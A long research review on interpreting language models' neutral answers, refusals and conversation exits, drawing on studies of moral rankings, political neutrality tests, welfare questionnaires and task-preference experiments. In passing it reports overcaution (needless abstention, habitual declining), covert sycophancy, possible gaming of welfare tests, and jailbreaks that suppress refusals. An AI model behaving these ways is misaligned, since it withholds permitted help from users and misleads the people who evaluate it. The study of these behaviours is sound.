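Pooling answers can hide such differences. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), pooling a model's moral choices produced a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices. A ranking fitted to pooled answers may therefore not describe any view the model has in a single conversation.

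### Bets that a model could decline

Complementary bets, the test for imprecise credence, seem to be missing from research on models too. Researchers have mostly asked models for probabilities instead. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked for forecasts about events based on stock returns and calculated how much money someone could be sure of making by betting against the answers. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make the incoherence ten times worse. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a simpler check of whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

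If a model gives a probability of 0.4 to both a claim and its negation, it may have two precise credences that don't add up to 1, or it may have an imprecise credence of 0.4 to 0.6 and report the lower end each time. In either case the model would decline $0.50 tickets on both sides, so a researcher would need the version of the test in which the agent already owns a ticket to tell the two cases apart.

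Tak and colleagues came a little closer by having models choose between gambles. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, usually preferred a bet with known 50–50 odds to one with the same payoff and unknown odds. The test didn't include a bet on the opposite result. If the model had avoided the unknown odds there too, no precise credence would have explained both choices.

### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

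Other studies allow neutral answers but don't improve either option. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models about 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection. An earlier study had drawn these values from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. In the abstract version, the researchers asked which of two values should take priority when they conflict. In the concrete version, the models chose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, and each action supported some of the values. A dilemma of this type might be whether to report a lie that is keeping someone alive.

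Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values once for each version and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They first used forced choice for both versions. They then added two neutral answers, one for "equal" and one for "it depends" or "cannot decide," first to the abstract questions alone and then to both versions. They left neutral answers out of the rankings.

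When neutral answers were available, the models chose them for 48.2 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons. Leaving those comparisons out brought the abstract ranking closer to the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

This suggests that the neutral answers were not random. Under forced choice, a model has to pick a side even on pairs where it has little or no preference, and those picks add noise to the ranking. But the new options may also have changed how the models answered the remaining questions. To check, one could rank the values using only the forced-choice answers to pairs on which the model later took a side. If the correlation was still about 0.7, the improvement would come from dropping the pairs that later got neutral answers.

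When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. This low correlation reflects the ranking method more than the models, and it doesn't show that their stated values are unrelated to their choices. A model that gives a neutral answer to 98 percent of the dilemmas leaves only 60 choices from which to rank 16 values. Those choices are also likely to come from unusual dilemmas, in which one action is much better for reasons that have little to do with the general importance of the values.

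### What "depends" can mean

A model asked whether privacy or protection should take priority may answer "it depends" because the prompt leaves out details needed to decide, such as whose privacy is at stake and what the danger is.

The model may also have a conditional preference. For example, it might always disclose an address to prevent a murder but never to recover a library book. It could then rank the options in every concrete case and still have no answer to the general question, just as someone with firm tastes in food and drink may be unable to say whether they prefer eating to drinking.

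If the two values are incomparable, the model might be unable to choose even when told exactly what the danger is and who would see the private information. It should remain unable to choose if one fewer person would see the information.

Finally, a model may answer "it depends" because of its training. Developers often train models to acknowledge both sides of a moral question, and a model could learn to do so whenever a prompt mentions two values. It would then answer "it depends" even when one action was better for both privacy and protection.

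Because the prompt combined "it depends" with "cannot decide," a single answer covers all four cases. The dilemmas help somewhat because they supply details that the abstract questions lack. The Llama models mostly chose an action in the dilemmas, although every model had given neutral answers to nearly half or more of the abstract comparisons. Conditional preferences or underdescribed questions would explain this better than incomparability. The 8-billion-parameter Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of the dilemmas. Habit seems the most likely cause, since it is hard to believe that almost none of 3,000 dilemmas had a better action.

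Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" about 70 percent of the time. If those answers expressed indifference, the two actions would have to be exactly tied in most of those cases, which is implausible. But the option described both actions as "equally valid/invalid," so choosing it could simply mean that both are acceptable.

A model may also give a neutral answer because it rejects both actions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to moral dilemmas with two options. Models and people often chose the compromise over either original option. A model that answers "depends" to the dilemma about the lie may have a clear preference that the prompt didn't allow it to state, such as telling the truth privately to the patient's doctor.

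### Offering a coin flip

Models don't choose every kind of neutral option so readily. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models the kidney-allocation choices that McElfresh and colleagues had given people, including an option to flip a coin. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the coin fairly often across the scenarios, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people did.

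A coin flip still allocates the kidney, so it is not a suitable answer when more facts are needed. Dickerson and colleagues therefore tried other wordings, including "I need more information" and a statement that the patients were too similar. The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these models may have had complete preferences. In a related test, the two DeepSeek models always favored the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking. An agent that ranks patients by age first never has to weigh age against health, so it has little reason to be undecided. Training may also discourage neutral answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people whose judgments developers use to align models generally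 have to pick one of two responses and can't report that they are unable to compare them.

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by people who could pick a patient or flip a coin. Before training, the models never flipped the coin. Afterward they flipped it often, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to flip it in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped. Some mismatch was inevitable because the participants disagreed and the prompt described only the patients. Still, the models learned to use the neutral option more readily than they learned when people use it. Rath's small model similarly learned to overuse "Cannot be determined."

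### Preferences that remain when a model abstains

A model can also abstain while leaning toward one side. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting statements about a fictional person, building or event and asked which was right. For example, one table might give a woman's nationality according to a government agency, and another a different nationality according to a social media user.

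Schuster and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to each option, rather than recording its reply, and how much this probability changed when they added the sources. Under forced choice, most models gave more weight to governments and newspapers than to individuals. The researchers then added the option "Can't be answered."

The models differed greatly in how much probability they gave to the new option. When the tables named no source, the average probability was 0.2 percent for OLMo-2 7B and 59.4 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. But the source rankings stayed transitive in all 13 models, and 11 produced the same overall order as before. With only four types of source, a model choosing at random would produce a transitive ranking 37.5 percent of the time. If all 13 chose at random and independently, the chance that every ranking would be transitive is about 3 in a million.

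Suppose a model gives a 60 percent probability to "Can't be answered," 25 percent to the government's version and 15 percent to the social media user's. Its most likely reply is an abstention, even though it favors the government's version over the user's. The abstention would be false only as a report that the model had no preference between the sources. Someone can lean toward one answer and still reasonably suspend judgment about which is right, as the juror Jane does.

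This differs from the collapse in Mahajan and colleagues' study partly because they discarded every neutral answer, while Schuster and colleagues kept the probabilities of the other options and so had data from every comparison. Schuster and colleagues' method might also recover a ranking of values from dilemmas in which a model nearly always answers "depends." It would work less well on models that reason at length before answering, since the final probabilities would mostly reflect the conclusion already reached.

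### Reasoning about someone else's incomplete preferences

In all of these studies, nobody knows for certain whether the model's own preferences are complete. A researcher can avoid this problem by describing someone else's preferences, leaving gaps on purpose, and asking the model what follows from them. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) did this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

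Suppose Maya ranks an apple first, then a banana, a cherry and a date. Her ranking doesn't determine whether she would rather have the apple and the date or the banana and the cherry, because the apple ranks above both items in the second bundle and the date ranks below both. On questions like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

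The models made different mistakes when the person's ranking of single items had gaps. If Maya prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, then she prefers apples to cherries. If no such chain connects two items, the question of which she prefers has no answer. Gemini and Claude often gave an answer anyway, for example by counting how many other items each item beat. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b tended to stop searching for a chain too early and declare items incomparable when a chain did connect them.

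Hosseini and colleagues then added the option "there is not enough information to decide." This option helped on some tasks, and Gemini became better at recognizing gaps in the ranking. But Claude started choosing it even when the answer followed from the ranking. Letting the models write programs didn't help with the bundles, because the models built the same assumption into the code.

These are mistakes in reasoning, and they don't show whether the models' own preferences are complete. But they suggest two ways a model's choices about its own preferences could mislead. A model with no view about two outcomes could still choose consistently by applying a simple rule, such as picking the option with the single best feature. A model could also report that it can't compare two options because it stopped comparing them too soon.

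Newer models seem more likely to hold back when they don't need to. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a gap in someone's preferences matters. For example, when a group choosing an apartment has given incomplete preferences, the model should choose an apartment if the same one is best however the gap is filled, and ask about the gap if it affects which one is best. GPT-6 Astra made the right type of decision in about 93 percent of 4,320 tasks, some of which involved unclear goals or impossible requirements instead of missing preferences. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in such tasks.

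A model with this tendency could answer "it depends" to a dilemma because a detail is missing, even if the detail wouldn't change its choice. The format of the reply also matters. In a further test with closely matched pairs of tasks, where the model should act in one and hold back in the other, GPT-6 Astra got both right in 77 percent of pairs. That rose to 98 percent when Li and colleagues specified what each type of reply had to contain.

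## Declining to take sides under a written policy

Models also stay out of disputes because their developers ask them to. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidelines for their models' behavior that cover contested questions. If a model must keep its opinions to itself whether or not it has any, its silence is no better evidence of suspended judgment than the abstention of an agent who declines everything out of habit.

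### What the rules ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Anthropic's model Claude to a person who has good personal values and is also very good at their job. In a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on politics and "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions," as most professionals who deal with the public do. A pharmacist who never mentions abortion to customers may have a firm view on it. Similarly, a Claude model that followed this instruction would be equally quiet whether or not it had a view. The quoted instruction covers only opinions that nobody asked for, so it does not explain why Claude would decline to answer a direct question.

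OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that users and developers can explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but that the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. These rules make a partisan answer hard to interpret as well. If a user asks for the case for rent control and the model makes it, we learn little about what the model thinks of rent control.

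The new Spec also seems to allow for views that the model doesn't act on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old one and found a new section in which OpenAI asks the model to flag when it disagrees with decisions made about it. OpenAI apparently expects a model might disagree with a decision and still go along with it. That section concerns oversight rather than politics, but the distinction between holding a view and acting on it is the same.

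The clearest example of a deliberately uninformative refusal is in an earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025), in its discussion of confidential instructions. A hidden message forbids the model to use the word "delve," and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. The approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that." Answering "no" would be a lie, and answering "yes" would give the secret away. OpenAI adds that the refusal itself should not reveal anything about the confidential contents, which means the model must also refuse when the word is absent. If it answered "no" whenever it truthfully could, users would learn to treat every refusal as a "yes." Similarly, a model that declined political questions only when it had a strong opinion would reveal which questions those were.

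That version also contains abstentions that reveal a view. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, the approved reply first declines to give direct financial advice, then adds that most people do better with broad index funds than with individual stocks. A researcher who recorded only the refusal would count the reply as an abstention and miss a fairly clear recommendation.

The limits of the rules can help to show whether they caused a refusal. OpenAI treats it as a violation if the model refuses to report average SAT scores by ethnicity, because these are facts. A model that declines to rate two parties' tax plans may be following a rule on objectivity. If it also declines to give the current top tax rate, it has probably learned to avoid the whole subject. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, so a rule against taking sides may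 not explain every neutral answer.

### Political questions with and without forcing

Researchers studying language models' political views often gave the models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people," and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed this research and found that most studies had forced the models to choose one of the four.

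Röttger and colleagues then found that models that had declined to pick an answer would pick one when the prompt insisted. But the answers changed depending on which instruction was used to force them, and when the researchers paraphrased the propositions. The models' positions changed again when they could write freely about a proposition. The models are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but it is still unclear how to interpret a forced answer.

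When Röttger and colleagues pressed models to answer, the answers shifted with the way they insisted. This suggests that the demand itself produced many of the answers. If a model had been withholding a view, different ways of insisting should have produced the same answer, just as a civil servant who keeps quiet about politics at work would name the same party to a pollster and to a friend.

They don't completely rule out a withheld view. An instruction can make a model more likely to agree with whatever it reads, and this tendency could outweigh a weak but real opinion. A stable answer doesn't prove that the model had a settled view either. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 that rent control does more harm than good. If forced to choose, it could say "more harm" every time, under any wording, which would show which way it leans but not how slightly. It could still reasonably suspend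 judgment when it is free to abstain.

A better experiment would lift the rule but still allow a neutral answer. The prompt could tell the model that it is free to share political opinions in this conversation, and that "I have no view" is just as acceptable as taking a side. Without the second statement, a model might treat permission to take a side as a request to argue for one. The table gives the expected results for four kinds of model, all of which decline under the rule.

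| What lies behind the abstention | Rule lifted, "no view" allowed | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| A settled view | takes a side | same side under most wordings |
| A slight leaning | "no view," or a hedged leaning | often the same side |
| No leaning | "no view" | side depends on the wording |
| A stock reply to political topics | still declines | could be stable or unstable |

Neither column is enough by itself. If a model answers "no view" when the rule is lifted, it may still have a slight leaning, which only the forced answers would help to detect. If it picks the same side whenever it is forced, lifting the rule would help to show whether it has a settled view or a slight leaning.

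Researchers can also test models without asking for their opinions. *IssueBench* (2025), by Röttger and colleagues, combines about 3,900 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about," with 212 political issues, both taken from real conversations between users and chatbots. The models often and persistently favored one side of an issue. On a subset of the issues, their writing was closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than Republican voters.

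A user who asks for a blog post isn't pressing the model for its opinion, so pressure to answer is less likely to explain these leanings than it is to explain answers to a forced questionnaire. But a blog post can lean to one side because most blog posts in the training data did. The slant would be better evidence of a view if it matched what the same model wrote when the rule was lifted, and if the model defended the position against a good objection. On an interpretationist account, it would be reasonable to attribute a view to the model if that view explained the slant, the writing without the rule and the defense, however often the model declined to state one.

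### What even-handedness scores measure

Developers run their own tests of political neutrality. Anthropic released one in November 2025 that uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. For example, one request might ask the model to argue for the Democratic approach to health care, and the other might ask it to argue for the Republican approach. Another language model then judges whether the two replies are equally helpful. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

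Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported low refusal rates for its own models, 3 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 5 percent for Opus 4.1. Grok 4 almost never refused, and Llama 4 had the highest rate, at 9 percent. Most of the difference between these rates and the reluctance that Röttger and colleagues found probably comes from the task. A model can help both sides with their arguments without giving an opinion of its own, so it could get a perfect score even if it held partisan views.

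The test described in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* penalizes opinions more directly. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with different political slants, and scores five kinds of bias. One is presenting political opinions as the model's own. Another is refusing to engage without good reason, so a model can't get a good score by declining everything. A model scores best by discussing every question fully without giving its own opinion. A model with strong views could learn to do this just as well as a model with none.

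The models were nearly objective when a prompt was neutral or slightly slanted, but showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. When they were biased, they most often gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's charged language. These opinions raise the same problem as the forced ones, since an angry prompt might bring out a view or create one. OpenAI's data could help to show which, because its prompts vary in slant. A model that agrees with angry users on both the left and the right is probably reflecting the prompt, while one that takes the same side whichever user is angry is more likely to have a view that it normally withholds.

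Training makes the neutral answers still harder to interpret. According to The Decoder, Anthropic doesn't want Claude to come across as either conservative or liberal, so it rewards neutral answers in training and uses system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. Such training favors answers that reveal no political leaning, much as the rule about "delve" favors answers that reveal no confidential instructions. The system prompt is easy to remove, so a researcher can measure how much of the neutrality comes from it by testing the model with and without it. The remaining neutrality could come from training, real indecision or both.

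### The bias toward inaction in moral dilemmas

Models do take a side on many moral dilemmas, but in some they favor inaction, which is easy to mistake for caution. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, PNAS, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When costs and benefits were set against a moral rule, the models usually preferred doing nothing to taking action. This preference, which psychologists call omission bias, was stronger in the models than in people.

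Advising someone to do nothing is an answer, so it doesn't count as an abstention. It could express a moral view, such as that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But a second experiment casts doubt on this interpretation, because most of the models were also biased toward the word "no" and changed their advice when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. People's decisions did not depend on the wording in this way.

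Suppose a user has promised to keep a friend's secret but could prevent some harm to strangers by revealing it. A model answers "no" to "Should I tell?" 90 percent of the time and "no" to "Should I keep quiet?" 40 percent of the time. It therefore recommends silence 90 percent of the time under the first wording and 60 percent under the second. On average, it recommends silence 75 percent of the time and answers "no" 65 percent of the time, so its preference for inaction is 25 points above an even split and its preference for "no" is 15 points above. A researcher who used only the first wording would have put the preference for inaction at 40 points.

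Cheung and colleagues found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the biases probably come from the fine-tuning. So even when a model takes a definite position on a dilemma, that position may be partly a result of fine-tuning.

The bias toward inaction could also distort the test for incomparability that varies the default option, because a model might keep whichever option is the default despite having a clear preference between the two. A researcher could check for this by first testing whether the model keeps $3,000 when it could swap it for $3,100.

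### Questions about the model's own mind

Models are often most reluctant when the question is about themselves. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) wanted to give models a 42-statement questionnaire on psychological well-being, covering matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. The prompt asked each model to answer as itself, not as it thought an AI should. In preliminary tests, most of the commercial models declined as often as 80 to 100 percent of the time. Tagliabue and Dung attribute this to post-training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional or introspective terms. They went ahead with three Claude models and one open model, Hermes 3, so their results come only from models that were willing to answer.

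They argue that if developers reward a model for writing that it can't have feelings, the denial is no evidence that it lacks them. By the same reasoning, if developers trained a model to say it was suffering, that claim would be no evidence of suffering. The argument is convincing where training produces the same sentence whatever the facts are. It applies less well to training that rewards accuracy, but nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's feelings, so developers can't simply reward them. Tagliabue and Dung add that a model can learn to deny having feelings from text that other models wrote, even if its own developer never rewarded the denial. Researchers therefore can't rule out a trained denial just because a developer's published methods don't mention one.

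Some developers train their models to express uncertainty, for example by saying they don't know whether an AI can have a certain feeling rather than denying that it can. Tagliabue and Dung prefer this approach for their purposes because the model can still discuss the question, but they warn that it may make the model avoid taking a stance and give artificially neutral answers.

The argument about denials also applies to expressions of uncertainty. If a model would write "I am uncertain whether I have feelings" regardless of its state, the sentence is no evidence that it has suspended judgment. But while rewarding a model for denying pain presumably changes what it writes without changing any pain it has, rewarding it for expressing uncertainty could make it uncertain. A child whose parents encourage an open mind about ghosts may likewise grow up with one. The model's statement of uncertainty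 could then be an accurate report of an attitude that the training created.

To find out, a researcher would have to examine the model's other responses. A model that has suspended judgment about its feelings should respond to evidence, for example by changing its estimate after reading a study that found models' self-reports unreliable. It should also avoid assuming either answer in other tasks, such as helping a user with a policy on the treatment of AI systems. The researcher could also ask control questions, such as whether the model has a stomach or can read French. If it expresses the same uncertainty about these, it is applying a stock phrase to any question about itself.

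The questionnaire isn't well suited to detecting stock neutrality. Its scale runs from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), with 4 for "neither agree nor disagree." Half of the statements are worded in the opposite direction, and the scoring subtracts the answers to these from 8. A model that always answered 1 would therefore get a mixture of 1s and 7s and look inconsistent, but a model that always answered 4 would score 4 on every statement. Tagliabue and Dung counted a set of answers as coherent if the standard deviation was below 2 on at least four of the six topics. The model that always answered 4 would have a standard deviation of 0 on all six, so it would count as coherent. Its total would be 168, exactly halfway between the lowest and highest possible scores.

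Their other experiment depends less on what models write about themselves. Each of the three Claude models could explore four virtual rooms or stay in the hallway. One room held messages on a topic the model had said it liked, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In one condition, each model received 200 coins and had to pay to enter a room. The favorite topic cost 20 coins and the criticism cost 2. In another, the model earned coins for entering a room, and it earned the most for entering the one with criticism.

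Tagliabue and Dung found that the models' choices often agreed with their stated preferences, though more clearly for some models and conditions than for others. Training could have shaped both, so the agreement doesn't show that either is free of its influence. But rewarding a model for saying "I'm not sure I have preferences" would not by itself explain why it kept paying 20 coins for one room when another cost 2. If a model said this but kept paying for the expensive room, its behavior would be better evidence about its preferences than its hedge. If it wandered between the rooms whatever they cost, the hedge would be easier to believe.

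## Opting out of tasks and leaving conversations

In the virtual rooms, Claude had to give something up when it made a choice. Other experiments go further and let a model's answer determine what it does next, so that declining means leaving a task undone or ending a conversation. In these experiments, models mostly keep declining the same kinds of task and accept the rest. They would show this pattern if they had a settled preference against those tasks, but not if they were undecided.

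### Ranking tasks against doing nothing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety and behavior, describes an early test. Anthropic showed the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever one it preferred. The tasks ranged from designing a cheap water filter to making a deadly opioid at home. Some were opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction."

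Anthropic gave each task an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, over 75 rounds of comparison. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing a task rated *d* points above the alternative is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 64 percent for a lead of 100 points and 91 percent for a lead of 400. Anthropic took the average rating of the opt-outs as a neutral point. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2 percent fell below it, compared with 7.9 percent of the tasks with a positive impact. Of the positive and ambiguous tasks combined, 90 percent were above it.

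Opus 4's choices don't fit an agent that declines everything out of habit, which would also have ranked doing nothing above the water filter task. They also don't fit an agent that couldn't compare harmful tasks with doing nothing, which would have picked arbitrarily and left about half of those tasks below the neutral point.

The neutral point may be too low, though. Developers train models to be helpful, so Opus 4 may have avoided "Do nothing" even when it had no wish to do the other task. This weakens the evidence that it liked the ordinary tasks but strengthens the evidence that it disliked the harmful ones, since it chose "Do nothing" over them even though a helpful model has reason to avoid that option.

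As with Mazeika and colleagues' fitted utilities, a rating exactly at the neutral point could reflect either indifference or incomparability.

### How the tests changed in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes a larger test with 3,600 tasks, most modeled on real use. The description doesn't mention opt-outs. If the model had no way to opt out, a low rating shows that it would rather do another task, but not that it would rather do nothing.

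The newer test provides better evidence that the preferences are stable. Anthropic reworded the instructions in several ways, for example by telling the model that other agents would complete any tasks it left. Most of the resulting rankings had correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. The exception was the ranking from asking for the most helpful task, which correlated only 0.48 with the model's preferences. In one case, Mythos Preview chose to develop an art installation about an animal's senses rather than a cheap water filter, while acknowledging that the filter was more useful. Its choices therefore weren't simply judgments about what would help people most.

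In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 added a second method. Anthropic generated versions of a task that differed in one property, such as difficulty or harmfulness, and counted how often the model chose each version over tasks from a fixed reference set. Aversion to harm was the largest effect that all the models shared. At least 80 percent of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 avoided most were also among the least-preferred tenth for each of the other models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reported the same aversion and a preference for high-stakes work.

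This method resembles a sweetening test because it makes a task better or worse in steps. A win rate that changes at every step fits a ranking better than it fits incomparability. But Anthropic reports averages over many pairs, which could change smoothly even if the model's choices on some pairs stayed arbitrary for several steps.

In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's findings on the model's welfare rest on metrics and test answers, and that Opus 5 seems better at giving the right answers. This is a serious objection to the results on harmful tasks, where the approved choice is obvious. It is a weaker objection to the finding that Opus 5 likes tightly constrained puzzles, since it is hard to see why a model would expect that choice to look good.

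### The ability to end a conversation

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 would leave a conversation. Another Claude model simulated 850 users, and Opus 4 could end each conversation at any time. It left most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help violating someone's privacy. It was least likely to leave conversations about coding, legal questions or explanations of concepts.

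A model can leave a conversation without disliking it. When two copies of Opus 4 talked to each other and could stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, typically after bringing the conversation to a natural close. Anthropic therefore counted only the simulated conversations that Opus 4 ended before the seventh turn.

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had recently given Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this as an easy precaution in case the models have welfare that matters, which the company is highly uncertain about. Claude should use the ability only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. It should not leave when a user may be at imminent risk of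 harming themselves or someone else. The user can't add messages to a conversation Claude has ended, but can start another immediately or edit an earlier message to create a new branch.

Under these rules, staying is less informative than leaving. If Claude stays through ten insults, it may not mind them, or it may be following the instruction to keep trying. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes the reverse problem in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was reportedly instructed to end the conversation whenever there was confrontation, stress or tension with the user. When it left, it could simply have been following that instruction.

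In interviews, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 said they wanted to be able to end abusive conversations, which they described as a minimal form of control rather than relief from distress. But for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic made five models choose between changes to their own treatment and small gains in helpfulness. The models chose the ability to end interactions only 23 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for forming lasting relationships. Any preference for being able to end interactions therefore seems weak.

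### Three ways to leave

Ensign and colleagues tested whether models from several developers would leave conversations, using three methods. In the first, the model could call a software tool, and in the second, it could write a code word. In the third, the researchers interrupted after the model's reply with a "well-being check," asking it to respond with one symbol to continue or another to switch to a new conversation.

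All three prompts told the model that its choice would not affect the current conversation, so asking to leave did not end it. These requests are closer to statements of preference than Opus 4's exits were, because Opus 4 could end the conversation.

Ensign and colleagues had three open models, with about 2 to 32 billion parameters, respond to the user messages in real ChatGPT conversations. The models asked to leave between 0.28 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the set of conversations. The researchers think these rates are overestimates for two reasons. First, in a separate test, models left up to four times as often when the conversation contained another model's reply instead of their own. Second, 22 percent of one model's exits under the well-being check were mistakes. For example, after a user had asked for a translation, the model would treat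 the check as more text to translate. Correcting for both problems gives an estimated range of 0.06 to 7 percent.

These mistakes show that a model can choose the exit without having any view about leaving. Asking the model to reason about and confirm its choice caught only 166 of the 1,852 false exits.

To compare more models, the researchers used a set of 1,630 prompts, most of them harmful requests. They had DeepSeek R1 generate the prompts from categories based largely on situations in which models had left, then selected and reworded them. The median exit rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open models. Rewording the prompt within one method mostly changed how often models left, while switching to another method also changed which requests led them to leave.

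A settled preference against a request should lead a model to leave it by any available method. Ensign and colleagues reply that people's preferences also depend on how a question is worded, but still matter. That is true, but a model that leaves a request under only one method may be responding more to the method than to the request. Leaving a request under all three methods is better evidence of a preference.

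Some exits seem to have little to do with disliking a task. When a user correctly pointed out an error, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left and explained that leaving would keep it from giving more wrong information. If that explanation is accurate, which is uncertain, the model left because it had lost confidence in its answers, though it was not undecided about whether to leave.

### Leaving without refusing

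Ensign and colleagues found exits without a refusal in 0 to 13 percent of the real conversations and concluded that exiting is a distinct behavior, not just another form of refusal.

These figures are only approximate for the tool and the code word. A model might use the exit and write nothing else, so the researchers couldn't see whether it would also have refused. They measured refusals separately and multiplied the probability of not refusing by the probability of leaving. If a model refuses a certain request half the time and leaves half the time, this gives a 25 percent chance of leaving without refusing. But if the model leaves in exactly the cases where it would have refused, the true figure is zero. The well-being check avoids this problem because it comes after the model's reply.

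Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, tended to make two Qwen models refuse less and leave the conversation more often. With some jailbreaks, the models left without refusing in as many as 34 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 2 percent without a jailbreak. One explanation is that they were still averse to the request and left because the jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. But they may have left because of the jailbreak itself. A researcher could check by adding the same jailbreak to harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, and seeing whether the models still left.

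Another experiment reduced refusals by altering the model's internal processing, without adding strange text to the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, exits without a refusal rose from 3 percent to as much as 31 percent, but only for some altered versions and some methods. Under the well-being check, two of the three altered versions left less often than the unaltered model. A blocked preference may explain some exits, but not the whole pattern.

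### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten developers. The models had to pick one of two tasks and start on it immediately. One experiment offered a short and a long version of the same task, such as sorting words or writing metaphors. Another offered pairs of questions, mostly from Quora. A third offered two professional tasks, and the researchers cut off the work without warning after 300 tokens, or a few hundred words.

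The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Such a question had a rating 310 points lower than an otherwise similar one, so a model would choose it over the other only about 14 percent of the time. The rating was 463 points lower for obscene questions and 120 points lower for questions with a high risk of harm.

Wang and colleagues call the avoidance of unwelcome answers covert sycophancy and suggest that models would rather say nothing than be honest and unflattering. But the models didn't have the option of saying nothing, and they answered the other question instead. A model that chooses to explain photosynthesis rather than tell a novelist that their book is dull might still give an honest review if that were the only request. The experiment would need an opt-out like the one in Anthropic's 2025 test to show that a model would rather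 not answer at all.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. The share of question triples that formed preference cycles fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this trend came from weaker models choosing options by their position. When the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position biases, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks. The correlation for professional tasks could easily be due to chance.

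The position biases were sometimes very large, as with Llama 3.3 70B, whose bias on professional tasks was equivalent to odds of 257 to 1 in favor of the first option. A choice by position could hide indifference or incomparability, or the model may not have compared the long task descriptions at all. Models that reasoned before answering had much smaller biases on average, which suggests that some of the bias comes from failing to compare the tasks.

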